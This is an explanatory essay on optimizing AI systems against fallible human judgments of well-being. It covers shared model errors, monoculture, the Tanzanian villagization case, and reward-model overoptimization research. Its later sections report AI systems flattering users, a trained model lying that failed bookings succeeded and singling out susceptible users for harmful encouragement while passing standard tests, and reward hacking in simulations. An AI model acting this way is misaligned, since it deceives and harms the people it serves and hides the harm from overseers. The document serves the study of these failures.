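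Ordinary examples can't distinguish these futures, because every happy person in them has both a human body and real experiences. A trillion more such examples wouldn't show which of the two matters. Less exotic options could raise the same problem. In most care homes, a resident who smiles and chats all day has people who care about him. A system could keep a resident smiling and chatting with artificial companions while his real friendships ended, and ordinary cases would be little help in judging whether this was good for him.

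People can be asked about imagined cases such as Nozick's experience machine, which most would refuse. But their answers rely on forecasts, which are often wrong even for ordinary events, and nobody has tried the machine. Even reports from users might not show whether the life is good for them, because they might say they were completely satisfied although most would have refused beforehand. Someone judging this life could match the earlier choice or the later report, but not both, so "human-level accuracy" has no clear meaning here.

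The size of this problem depends on how far people's values carry over from one situation to another. The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Many outcomes may turn out to be impossible, so the AI needs to know about a huge number of acceptable alternatives. The paper then allows some generalization by sorting outcomes into groups whose members are equally good. It argues that this may not help much, because the AI still needs just as many alternative groups if the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together.

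But even this version assumes that one group reveals nothing about another, which seems too pessimistic for human values. A man who has always hated being confined would probably hate it in a new kind of care home too. The couples and relatives in earlier studies did better than chance partly because people's wishes are consistent in this way, though it is unclear how far that consistency extends. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked language models about lives with invented influences, most models guessed from similar, familiar cases. People may do the same when they judge a life unlike any they know.

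### Which human errors are dangerous?

The inequality above helps sort the errors researchers have found in human judgment. An error is dangerous if it makes a bad option look better than the good ones, and less dangerous if it only makes an option look worse than it is.

| Human error | Likely effect of a wider search |
|---|---|
| Similar random noise in every rating | Little harm, unless extreme errors are common |
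| Rating every option too low by the same amount | No change in which option wins |
| Expecting a stable disability to be worse than it is | Some good options are missed |
| Underestimating severe pain | Painful options win more often |
| Expecting a pleasure to last longer than it does | Options whose benefits fade win more often |
| Overlooking part of a person's life | That part may be given up for small gains |
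| Misjudging a rare option badly | Disaster, if the option is overrated and the list is long enough |
| Misjudging a life nobody has lived | Unknown |

The error about disability can still do harm when the alternative is worse, as in the earlier example of healthy people who feared paralysis more than severe chronic pain. They overestimated the harm of paralysis by 2 points and underestimated that of pain by 1. If these were their only errors and stayed the same size, the inequality would limit the loss to 3 points however many treatments they considered.

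Underestimating pain is more worrying because the error might grow as the pain gets worse. Most experiments on empathy gaps compared people in two states, such as before and after exercise, so they can't show how quickly the gap grows. Surrogates who are unsure also tend to assume that patients want treatment. A system that copied both errors could favour treatments that prolong life but cause great pain, and a longer search might find more extreme treatments of this kind.

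The impact bias is probably less dangerous in itself. The assistant professors overestimated how happy tenure would make them by less than a point on a seven-point scale. But an optimizer could search for the options with the largest gap between initial appeal and lasting effect. The forecasting studies tested a few common events, such as breakups and elections, so they can't show how large that gap could become.

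The studies of couples, surrogates and forecasts mainly report average accuracy in situations that researchers chose. They did not measure the largest errors, how often those errors make a bad option look excellent, or how well people judge lives unlike any that exist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs testing under the selection pressure it will guide, though it notes that not every proxy becomes harmful. To test judgments of well-being this way, researchers would let an optimizer search for options that people rate highly, then check how those options turn out. They could do this fairly safely with meals, holidays or daily schedules, but they could learn whether people had judged a new way of living correctly only after someone had lived that way.

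## What changes when one judge decides for millions?

A system that picks the best of ten treatments for each of a billion patients searches no harder for any one patient than a doctor choosing among ten, but its mistakes reach far more people. In the earlier example, where one option in 10,000 looked excellent but was disastrous, a search of ten options included such an option only 0.1% of the time. Across a billion searches, that would still harm about a million people.

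A central judge would harm as many people as a billion separate judges with the same failure rate, so scale alone isn't an argument against a central judge. The two cases differ in whether the mistakes go in the same direction.

### Shared and independent errors

Suppose a judge estimates how much a policy would improve each person's life, and each estimate is typically wrong by 1 unit in a random direction. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel when the judge adds up the estimates. For N people,

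typical error in the total = √N × typical error per person.

Now suppose the judge also rates the policy 0.1 units too high for everyone. The total from a shared error like this grows in proportion to N.

| People | Total from independent errors of 1 unit | Total from a shared error of 0.1 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | About 32,000 | 100 million |

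The shared error makes up only about 1% of the judge's average squared error, so an accuracy test would barely detect it, but it could reverse a decision. If the policy would make people 0.05 units worse off on average, the judge would expect a gain of 0.05 and adopt it, causing a total loss of 50 million units.

One patient's good luck doesn't make up for another's wrong treatment, even if the errors cancel in the total. When a system chooses separately for each person, the expected harm is the same whether its errors are shared or independent, but the harm is spread differently. Suppose each of a billion people runs a 1% risk of a disastrous choice. With independent judges, about 10 million people suffer, give or take 3,000. With one judge whose mistake would affect everyone, there is a 99% chance that nobody suffers and a 1% chance that everybody does. Only the single judge risks a universal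 catastrophe. With independent judges, about 990 million unharmed people could notice what went wrong and help the rest.

People share errors too, as when healthy people underestimate pain. Unlike copies of one model, though, people differ in their experiences and tastes, so some of their mistakes point in opposite directions.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. In hiring, the usual example, over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same service to screen applications, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023). *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even if nothing unexpected happens. Two firms might each do better by switching to an algorithm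 more accurate than their own, yet hire worse people overall, because two independent rankings contain more information than one.

Using models from several companies would help if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions that had three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, so improving the models may not solve the problem.

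Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The effective number of independent votes from k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors).

The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine judges as accurate as these models but with independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

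Panels of people provided about twice as many independent votes. But Kohli scored every answer against the majority view of 100 people, so mistakes that most people share counted as correct.

The same formula gives similar results for other tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to models that label products for online shops, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applied it to copies of one model that forecast events.

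| Panel | Correlation between errors | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models judging sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and instructions labelling products | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 10 copies of one model forecasting events | 0.68 | 1.4 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. If people began to copy the models, their errors would become more alike too. Spiro found no clear sign of this among the skilled forecasters on one website, though the test could easily have missed a small effect.

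Models may also agree just because some questions are harder than others. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared in one large set of models, though some remained in a more varied set. But they inferred a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a blind spot that all the models share can look like a hard question. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer, and difficulty measured this way explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

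Every model may misjudge the same person because the models were trained similarly or because the question is hard. The effect on that person is the same, but the remedy differs, because adding another model won't help if the question is too hard for all of them.

None of these tasks involved judging well-being. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) came closer by studying the values people want a chatbot's answers to reflect. After a loss, for example, one person may want comfort that draws on her faith, while another wants a secular reply. The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday requests, and preferences varied widely within every country. But all 21 models tested leaned towards secular answers that emphasize self-expression, and the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preference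 scores.

The models could produce other answers when asked. With ordinary sampling, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked for four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. So the models' default behaviour, rather than a lack of information about what other people want, caused at least part of this shared error.

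Some objections to monoculture are weaker than they look. Critics such as Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, worry that the same people will lose out everywhere. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked at random, though some of those rejected may have been unsuitable. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job without changing how many people do. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applicants who found work also got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model.

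This reply works less well for judgments of well-being because good care, unlike jobs, isn't limited to a fixed number of places. If one model underestimates the pain of a common illness, every patient with that illness may get too little relief, and no one else necessarily benefits.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

A judge who decides for many people often has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, while a judge who decides for one person needs to know only which options are better for her.

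Suppose a care service can offer extra help to either Anna or Ben, and a judge can predict all of their choices perfectly, including choices between lotteries. From Anna's choices, the judge can build a scale on which the worst life open to her scores 0 and the best scores 1. The help would raise her from 0.3 to 0.6. On a similar scale, it would raise Ben from 0.5 to 0.7, so Anna seems to gain more. But if the judge doubles all of Ben's numbers, the scale still predicts his choices perfectly, and his gain becomes 0.4. In general, if a scale u predicts someone's choices, so does

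a × u + b

for any positive a and any b. Perfect knowledge of what each person would choose leaves a open, so it can't reveal who gains more. Using reported feelings doesn't avoid the problem, because two people who both rate their lives at 7 may mean different things.

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of different people's well-being are value judgments, not facts, because nobody can look into two minds and measure both. He still thought these comparisons had an important role in economics. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Binmore (2009) warns that if people's gains couldn't be compared, rational ethics would have little content.

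John Harsanyi, another economist, proposed making the comparison in imagination. An observer asks whether she would rather have Anna's life with Anna's tastes or Ben's life with Ben's tastes. If Ben likes being alone, she mustn't imagine his quiet evenings with her own love of company. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, combined people's scales into a weighted sum:

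social welfare = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Each u is one person's scale, and each w sets how much a unit on that scale counts. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights are objective depends on how much factual information the observer has.

People probably do this exercise badly. In Van Boven and Loewenstein's experiments, people who imagined themselves in someone else's place let their own thirst affect what they imagined. Even if people did it well, an observer who took on everything about Ben that affects his well-being might no longer be the same person, so it's unclear whose preference the comparison would express.

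According to Jake Nebel's online comment on Harsanyi's theorem, the philosopher John Broome thinks that when we judge whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we also settle how large the two benefits are. On this view, there is no separate fact about their size for a judge to find out first.

The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that some comparisons are obvious anyway. When Rome burned, the other Romans lost more than Nero gained. One can therefore allow a range of weights and accept only the conclusions that hold throughout it. If a unit on Ben's scale is worth between half and twice a unit on Anna's, his gain is between 0.1 and 0.4 on her scale. Her gain is 0.3, so the comparison is undecided. If the help raised her by 0.6 instead, she would gain more than Ben at every weight in the range.

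An optimizer that settled on one set of weights would apply it to every close case. Suppose people in one region tend to use the ends of a satisfaction scale, while people in another stay near the middle. A system that maximized total reported satisfaction would direct help towards the first region because scores there change more, even if it predicted everyone's answers perfectly.

### Villagization in Tanzania

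President Julius Nyerere tried to plan better lives for millions of Tanzanians. Under a policy called ujamaa, or familyhood, he wanted farmers who lived scattered across the countryside to move into villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water. Nancy Spalding (1996) writes in *The Tanzanian peasant and Ujamaa* that people admired Nyerere for his integrity and devotion to them, although many of his policies failed.

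*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, describes what happened. Nyerere at first insisted that people join the villages voluntarily, but the results disappointed him, and he made village life compulsory in December 1973. Officials moved at least 5 million people, burned or pulled down many of their houses, and threatened to withhold famine relief from anyone who resisted. About 60% of the new villages stood on semiarid land unsuitable for permanent farming, and Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975.

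Some of the harm came from planners misjudging what would make farmers better off. They assumed that traditional methods were backward. For example, they insisted on single crops in straight rows, although evidence was growing that some crop mixtures were productive and better for the land.

But the planners judged the farmers' wishes correctly. Nyerere turned to compulsion because he could see that many of them didn't want to move, and he believed he knew better what was good for them. A system that correctly predicted every farmer's choice could have made the same mistake by overruling those choices for the sake of the farmers' welfare.

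Most of the settlement schemes of the 1960s had also failed, but they were small, and they ended when officials closed them or people gradually left. After 1973, coercion spread the damage from a similar misjudgment across most of the countryside.

The government also cut itself off from feedback that might have corrected it. Officials advanced their careers by reporting how many people they had moved, so a few truckloads of angry families at a site marked with stakes counted as a village. The number of villagers became a proxy for how well they lived. Nyerere announced that 13 million people were living in villages and called it a tremendous achievement. The authorities had punished earlier critics. In 1968, they banned an association of 15 villages that had formed on their own and protested an order to grow tobacco. During a regional resettlement drive that began in 1970, they barred a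 member of parliament who had sided with villagers from running again.

The harm can't be divided exactly between these causes. The food imports began in 1973, but the general order came only that December, so compulsory villagization probably can't explain all the imports. Still, the contrast with the 1960s suggests that misjudging people's welfare would have done much less damage if they had been free to refuse or leave.

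Lal (2012), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, objects that Scott and others make ujamaa look too rigid and sinister. Drawing on newspapers, archives and interviews with elderly villagers, Lal describes a policy full of conflicting aims. For instance, leaders told villagers to rely on themselves while promising them the services of a welfare state. If Lal is right, Tanzania never had one judge with one plan, so it's an imperfect model of a single AI system that decides for millions.

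People's later opinions can't settle whether the policy was good for them, because the policy also changed their attitudes. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2024) compared people who were at primary school during ujamaa with older and younger people, in districts with more and less villagization. Those with more exposure identified more strongly with the nation and trusted state institutions more, but demanded less democratic accountability. The researchers think political lessons in the village schools were the main cause. A powerful AI system could likewise change people until they approved of its choices.

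### What a central judge does better

Scott thinks central planning suits some tasks, such as controlling epidemics, where experts need standard information from many places. He contrasts wheat, which grows well on large farms with little attention, with raspberries, which need constant care from someone who knows the crop. Choosing a vaccine for a country may be more like growing wheat, and helping a lonely widower more like growing raspberries.

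Averages are also easier to predict than individuals. GPT-5.4 matched a particular person's choice between two lives 68% of the time, but its testers estimate that it picked the life most people preferred in over 90% of pairs. When a decision has to be the same for everyone, such as whether to clean up a city's air, the average effect may be most of what a planner needs to know. A judge who is often wrong about individuals can still estimate that average accurately, as long as the errors aren't shared.

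A single model is also easier to check. Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes depend on one algorithm instead of many that interact. Their argument is supported by how few people researchers need to sample to find a small shared error. If individual errors are typically 1 unit, researchers who compare the model's estimates with the true values for about 800 randomly chosen people have an 80% chance of detecting a shared error of 0.1 units. Across a billion people, that error would total 100 million units. Researchers who found it could correct it for everyone at once, whereas retraining a billion human judges would take years.

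Such a check requires a reliable measure of well-being. If patients can't express their pain, a survey won't show that the model underestimates it. It is even harder to check how the model weighs one person's well-being against another's, since there may be no correct answer to compare with.

A central system can also learn from harms too rare for any one doctor to notice. If a treatment seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a doctor who gives it to 500 people will probably never see a case, but a system that follows a million patients would record about 100. But to find out whether another treatment would be better, some patients have to receive it, and a single algorithm tends to favour familiar options over uncertain ones that might turn out better. Hedden and Raghavan take this objection to monoculture more seriously than the one about exclusion. They suggest combining many algorithms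 into one, which can work at least as well as using them separately. The models Kohli tested were probably too alike to gain much from being combined.

A faulty correction would reach everyone at once as well, so a careful operator would try each change on a few thousand people first.

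## What has happened when AI was optimized against human judgment?

Developers have been optimizing AI systems against human judgments for years. Most of these judgments are about which of two answers is better, not how someone's life is going, but the results still show how well fallible judgments work as a target for strong optimization.

Developers usually optimize AI against human judgment through reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, a language model writes several answers to each request, and people say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then use the reward model's score as the proxy, adjusting the language model so that its answers score higher.

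Moderate optimization against human judgment works well. In 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without comparable training. But reward models also pick up accidental patterns. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. This led to overoptimization, where raising the proxy score makes the real result worse.

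### True scores that rise and then fall

Measuring where overoptimization begins would take a huge number of human ratings, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. When they optimized against the smaller models, the gold model's scores for the resulting answers first rose and then fell.

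For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √K.

K measures how far the optimized answers depart from the original model's behaviour, and for best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how fast errors reduce it, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores.

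If the reward models' errors had been bell-curve noise unrelated to quality, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because the search reached answers unlike those in the reward models' training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so a reward model learns to score longer answers higher at any length. A strong search then produces answers that are far too long.

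*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover as a proxy is optimized.

### How many comparisons does a search need?

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear rule for how the gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, did. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The proxies learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to up to 1,000 requests. The researchers then ran searches of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. With M comparisons, the largest gain grew roughly as

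√min(ln M, K).

The gain therefore depends on whichever is smaller, the information in the comparisons or the strength of the search. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57% for a formula in which the gain grows in proportion to M.

The reasoning behind the formula starts from how little M comparisons can reveal. Each comparison involves two options, so together they cover at most 2M. In the researchers' model, the system knows nothing about any other option, which is therefore only average as far as it can tell. At best, it can find the best of the 2M options it has information about. If only a share p of all options is relevant to the case at hand, about 2pM of these remain. When true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, this gives

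gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

For a best-of-n search with large n, K is about ln n − 1. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with ln(pM), so n should grow in proportion to pM. Searching ten times as many options therefore requires at least ten times as many comparisons. In their model, including each of n relevant options even once requires at least n/(2p) comparisons.

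| Options searched (n) | Fewest comparisons if every option is relevant | Fewest if 1% are relevant | Comparisons if every relevant pair is compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50,000 | About 500,000 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 50 million | About 500 billion |

The last column is included because the minimum isn't enough to guarantee a good choice, since a single comparison gives little information about either option. The researchers' proof that a system can come close to the theoretical limit relies on comparing every pair in a chosen set of options, which takes far more data.

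These counts shouldn't be taken literally, because real reward models can apply what they learn about one answer to similar ones, as the proxies must have done to succeed on new requests. The researchers treat p as a rough measure of this ability. Their theorem sets an upper limit on how much good a search can do. It doesn't prove that searching further does harm, though they warn that doing so risks overoptimization. Their experiments tested how the peak gain grows with the amount of data, not whether n should grow exactly in proportion to it.

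Even with enough data for the search, returns diminish quickly. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

The researchers also simulated inaccurate judges by adding random noise to the gold model's preferences. This reversed 33.6% of them, which is similar to the share of patients' choices that relatives get wrong. The same formula still explained about 95% of the variation, so a system can learn a lot from judges who are often wrong if their mistakes are random. A shared bias, such as the Swiss relatives' lean towards treatment, would not average out.

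### The limits of a gold model

In these experiments, the gold model is right by definition. With real people, there is a second gap, between what they say they prefer and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The human judges approved, so a reward model that copied their judgments perfectly would have rewarded the behavior too. Likewise, a model that perfectly copied people who underestimate pain would also underestimate it.

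So the experiments measure only the harm from imperfectly copying the judge, and any harm from the judge's own mistakes would add to it. They may also understate the harm from imperfect copying, because the gold model and its proxies are all language models and probably share some blind spots that people don't have. Aouad and colleagues say that tests with human preferences remain to be done.

A gold model can also be a poor stand-in for the truth. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true goal for a language model. They didn't train a system directly on the reward model for comparison, because they found that with enough optimization, the system could exploit the reward model's errors too.

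### Traffic, epidemics and diabetes

Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem in four other settings by writing down the true goal themselves. In each, they chose a proxy that correlated with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, then trained a system to maximize the proxy.

| Setting | True goal | Flaw in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic with some self-driving cars | Short journeys for everyone | Counts average speed instead |
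| Lockdown rules in an epidemic | A balance of several costs | Leaves out some political costs |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | The patient's health | Gives priority to saving money on insulin |
| Robot that waters tomatoes | Watered plants | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered |

In every setting, the correlation broke down and the result was worse than ordinary behaviour. The next table gives the true scores, including those from the language setting. Higher scores are better, and each setting has its own scale.

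| Setting | Ordinary behaviour | Optimized for the proxy | Optimized for the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.3 | −57.4 | −0.9 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| Language | 16.4 | 9.2 | Not tested |

Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic on ordinary roads, where faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. But the self-driving cars learned to raise the average by blocking the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway sped up, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block slip roads, so this hardly affected the correlation between higher average speeds and shorter journeys.

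The insulin system shows that decisions that each look normal can add up to a bad outcome. If a system gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step, it stays close to ordinary practice, but over time the patient's blood sugar can move far outside the healthy range. A doctor who checked one dose at a time might find nothing wrong.

In all four settings, training on the true goal gave much better results, so the proxy caused the poor results, not the training method. But Laidlaw and colleagues took the traffic, epidemic and insulin settings from earlier research on proxies that fail, so their results don't show how often proxies fail.

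### Do reward models make extreme errors?

The evidence on the size of reward models' errors is more encouraging. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors, which can cancel the benefits of a long search, in two reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters.

The researchers first had the larger model score 16,000 short texts written by a language model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for random strings of text also looked light-tailed for the smaller model, but were ambiguous for the larger. Ordinary sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the researchers then used a search method that changes a text piece by piece to raise its score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model would almost never have written it. A system could therefore gain little by occasionally producing such texts.

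This supports the optimistic side, with some reservations. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores, not the errors in them, though light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors. Their search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. They also think that real errors probably depend on quality, in which case light tails guarantee much less. The falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments also suggest that errors depend on quality.

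### ChatGPT's flattering update

When an AI system trained on people's judgments goes wrong in real use, the judges may have been inaccurate, the system may have influenced them, or their judgments may have measured something other than their well-being.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

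The company had made several changes at once, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It initially believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of each change.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal: users' clicks, preferences and habits. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well on both the trial and the reward signal.

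The problem was mostly that users' clicks measured what they liked at the time, perhaps accurately, rather than whether the responses helped them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A man who asks whether to leave his job may enjoy hearing that he is brave, but he won't find out whether the advice was good until months later.

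People don't always rate flattering answers higher, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of ratings that developers use for training. The answers people preferred were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the difference was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect on a system's behaviour. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, flattery doesn't affect their quality, and quality follows a bell curve. A reward model scores quality perfectly, except that it rates flattering answers 0.2 standard deviations too high. The highest-rated of 10 answers will be flattering about 58% of the time, the highest-rated of 1,000 about 66%, and the highest-rated of a million about 73%. The chosen answer is never more than 0.2 standard deviations worse than the best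 one, so any single reader loses little. But if flattery also does harm that the ratings don't reflect, such as encouraging a bad decision, that harm becomes more common as the number of answers to choose from grows.

### Manipulating the people who give the ratings

Thumbs-up ratings also give a system a reason to influence the people who click. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that had already been through safety training. It talked to simulated users played by other language models, and the researchers repeatedly trained it on the users' ratings. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour in four kinds of conversation:

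| Conversation | Learned behaviour | Why the ratings rewarded it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | Encouraging users who want to take drugs or be violent | These users like support for what they want |
| Booking a trip | Claiming that a failed booking succeeded | Users can't see the error |
| Whether to try something harmful | Leaving out the drawbacks | Users who try it enjoy it at first and rate later messages higher |
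| Politics | Agreeing with users' views, however extreme | Users like agreement |

The users with failed bookings judged inaccurately because they didn't know what had happened. Those who wanted encouragement accurately reported that they liked it, but their liking it was a poor measure of what was good for them. The system changed what the users considering something harmful did, which changed how they felt when they rated it.

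In a further experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The system learned to recognize these users from clues about their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. If 2% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 had been equally susceptible, that would have been 10 million people.

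The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, although it improved the system's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking conversations the system replaced lies about failed bookings with subtler attempts to talk users out of the trip, such as asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

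When the researchers let the trained system write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the result suggests that an operator can't rely on a system's statements about a user's well-being to tell whether training has distorted its advice.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed some to reward bad advice. They concede that the setup in which users enjoy a harmful choice is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that training can lead a model to find and exploit susceptible people, but they don't measure how common such people are. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead real people who rated their answers to factual and coding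 questions.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies have optimized against people's behaviour for longer and on a larger scale. Their ranking systems predict which posts a user will click on, share, reply to or linger over, and put those posts first.

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about two sets of posts: the ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown them first, and the ten latest from accounts they followed. For each post, users said whether they wanted to see others like it.

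The ranking favoured angry posts, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. It also favoured posts hostile to the other political side, and users felt worse about that side after reading the posts it chose. Overall, users liked these posts slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political ones less, by 0.18. The ranking did worst on politics, where people often react to posts they would rather not see.

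Experiments at Twitter had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. It may have predicted engagement very well, in which case its main fault was using engagement as a sign of what people want.

Milli and colleagues also sorted each user's roughly 20 posts by what the user had asked for. The resulting selection was happier and less angry. It contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side. What people ask to see may also differ from what is good for them or for others. The study covered only one moment. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about political opponents.

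*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values these users said they held. The researchers scored posts on 19 values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted, so the ranking tended to favour the values they cared about less.

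Replies are the likely cause. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but their replies were much less closely tied to those values, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it, argue with those, and then see even more.

Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and their data on users' own behaviour included only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. The mismatch was also much larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second sample, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

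### Feeling understood

The social media studies didn't follow how people's lives went afterwards. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, with a three-week experiment on 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with an AI talked to it every other day about topics such as relationships, careers and habits.

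People who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it, found it more helpful and felt better after their conversations than those who used the neutral one. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as close friends and family. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

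In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of AI and chose the one they would most like to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, mostly because they thought it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Training a system on such choices, or on how people feel after a conversation, would therefore probably make it more sycophantic.

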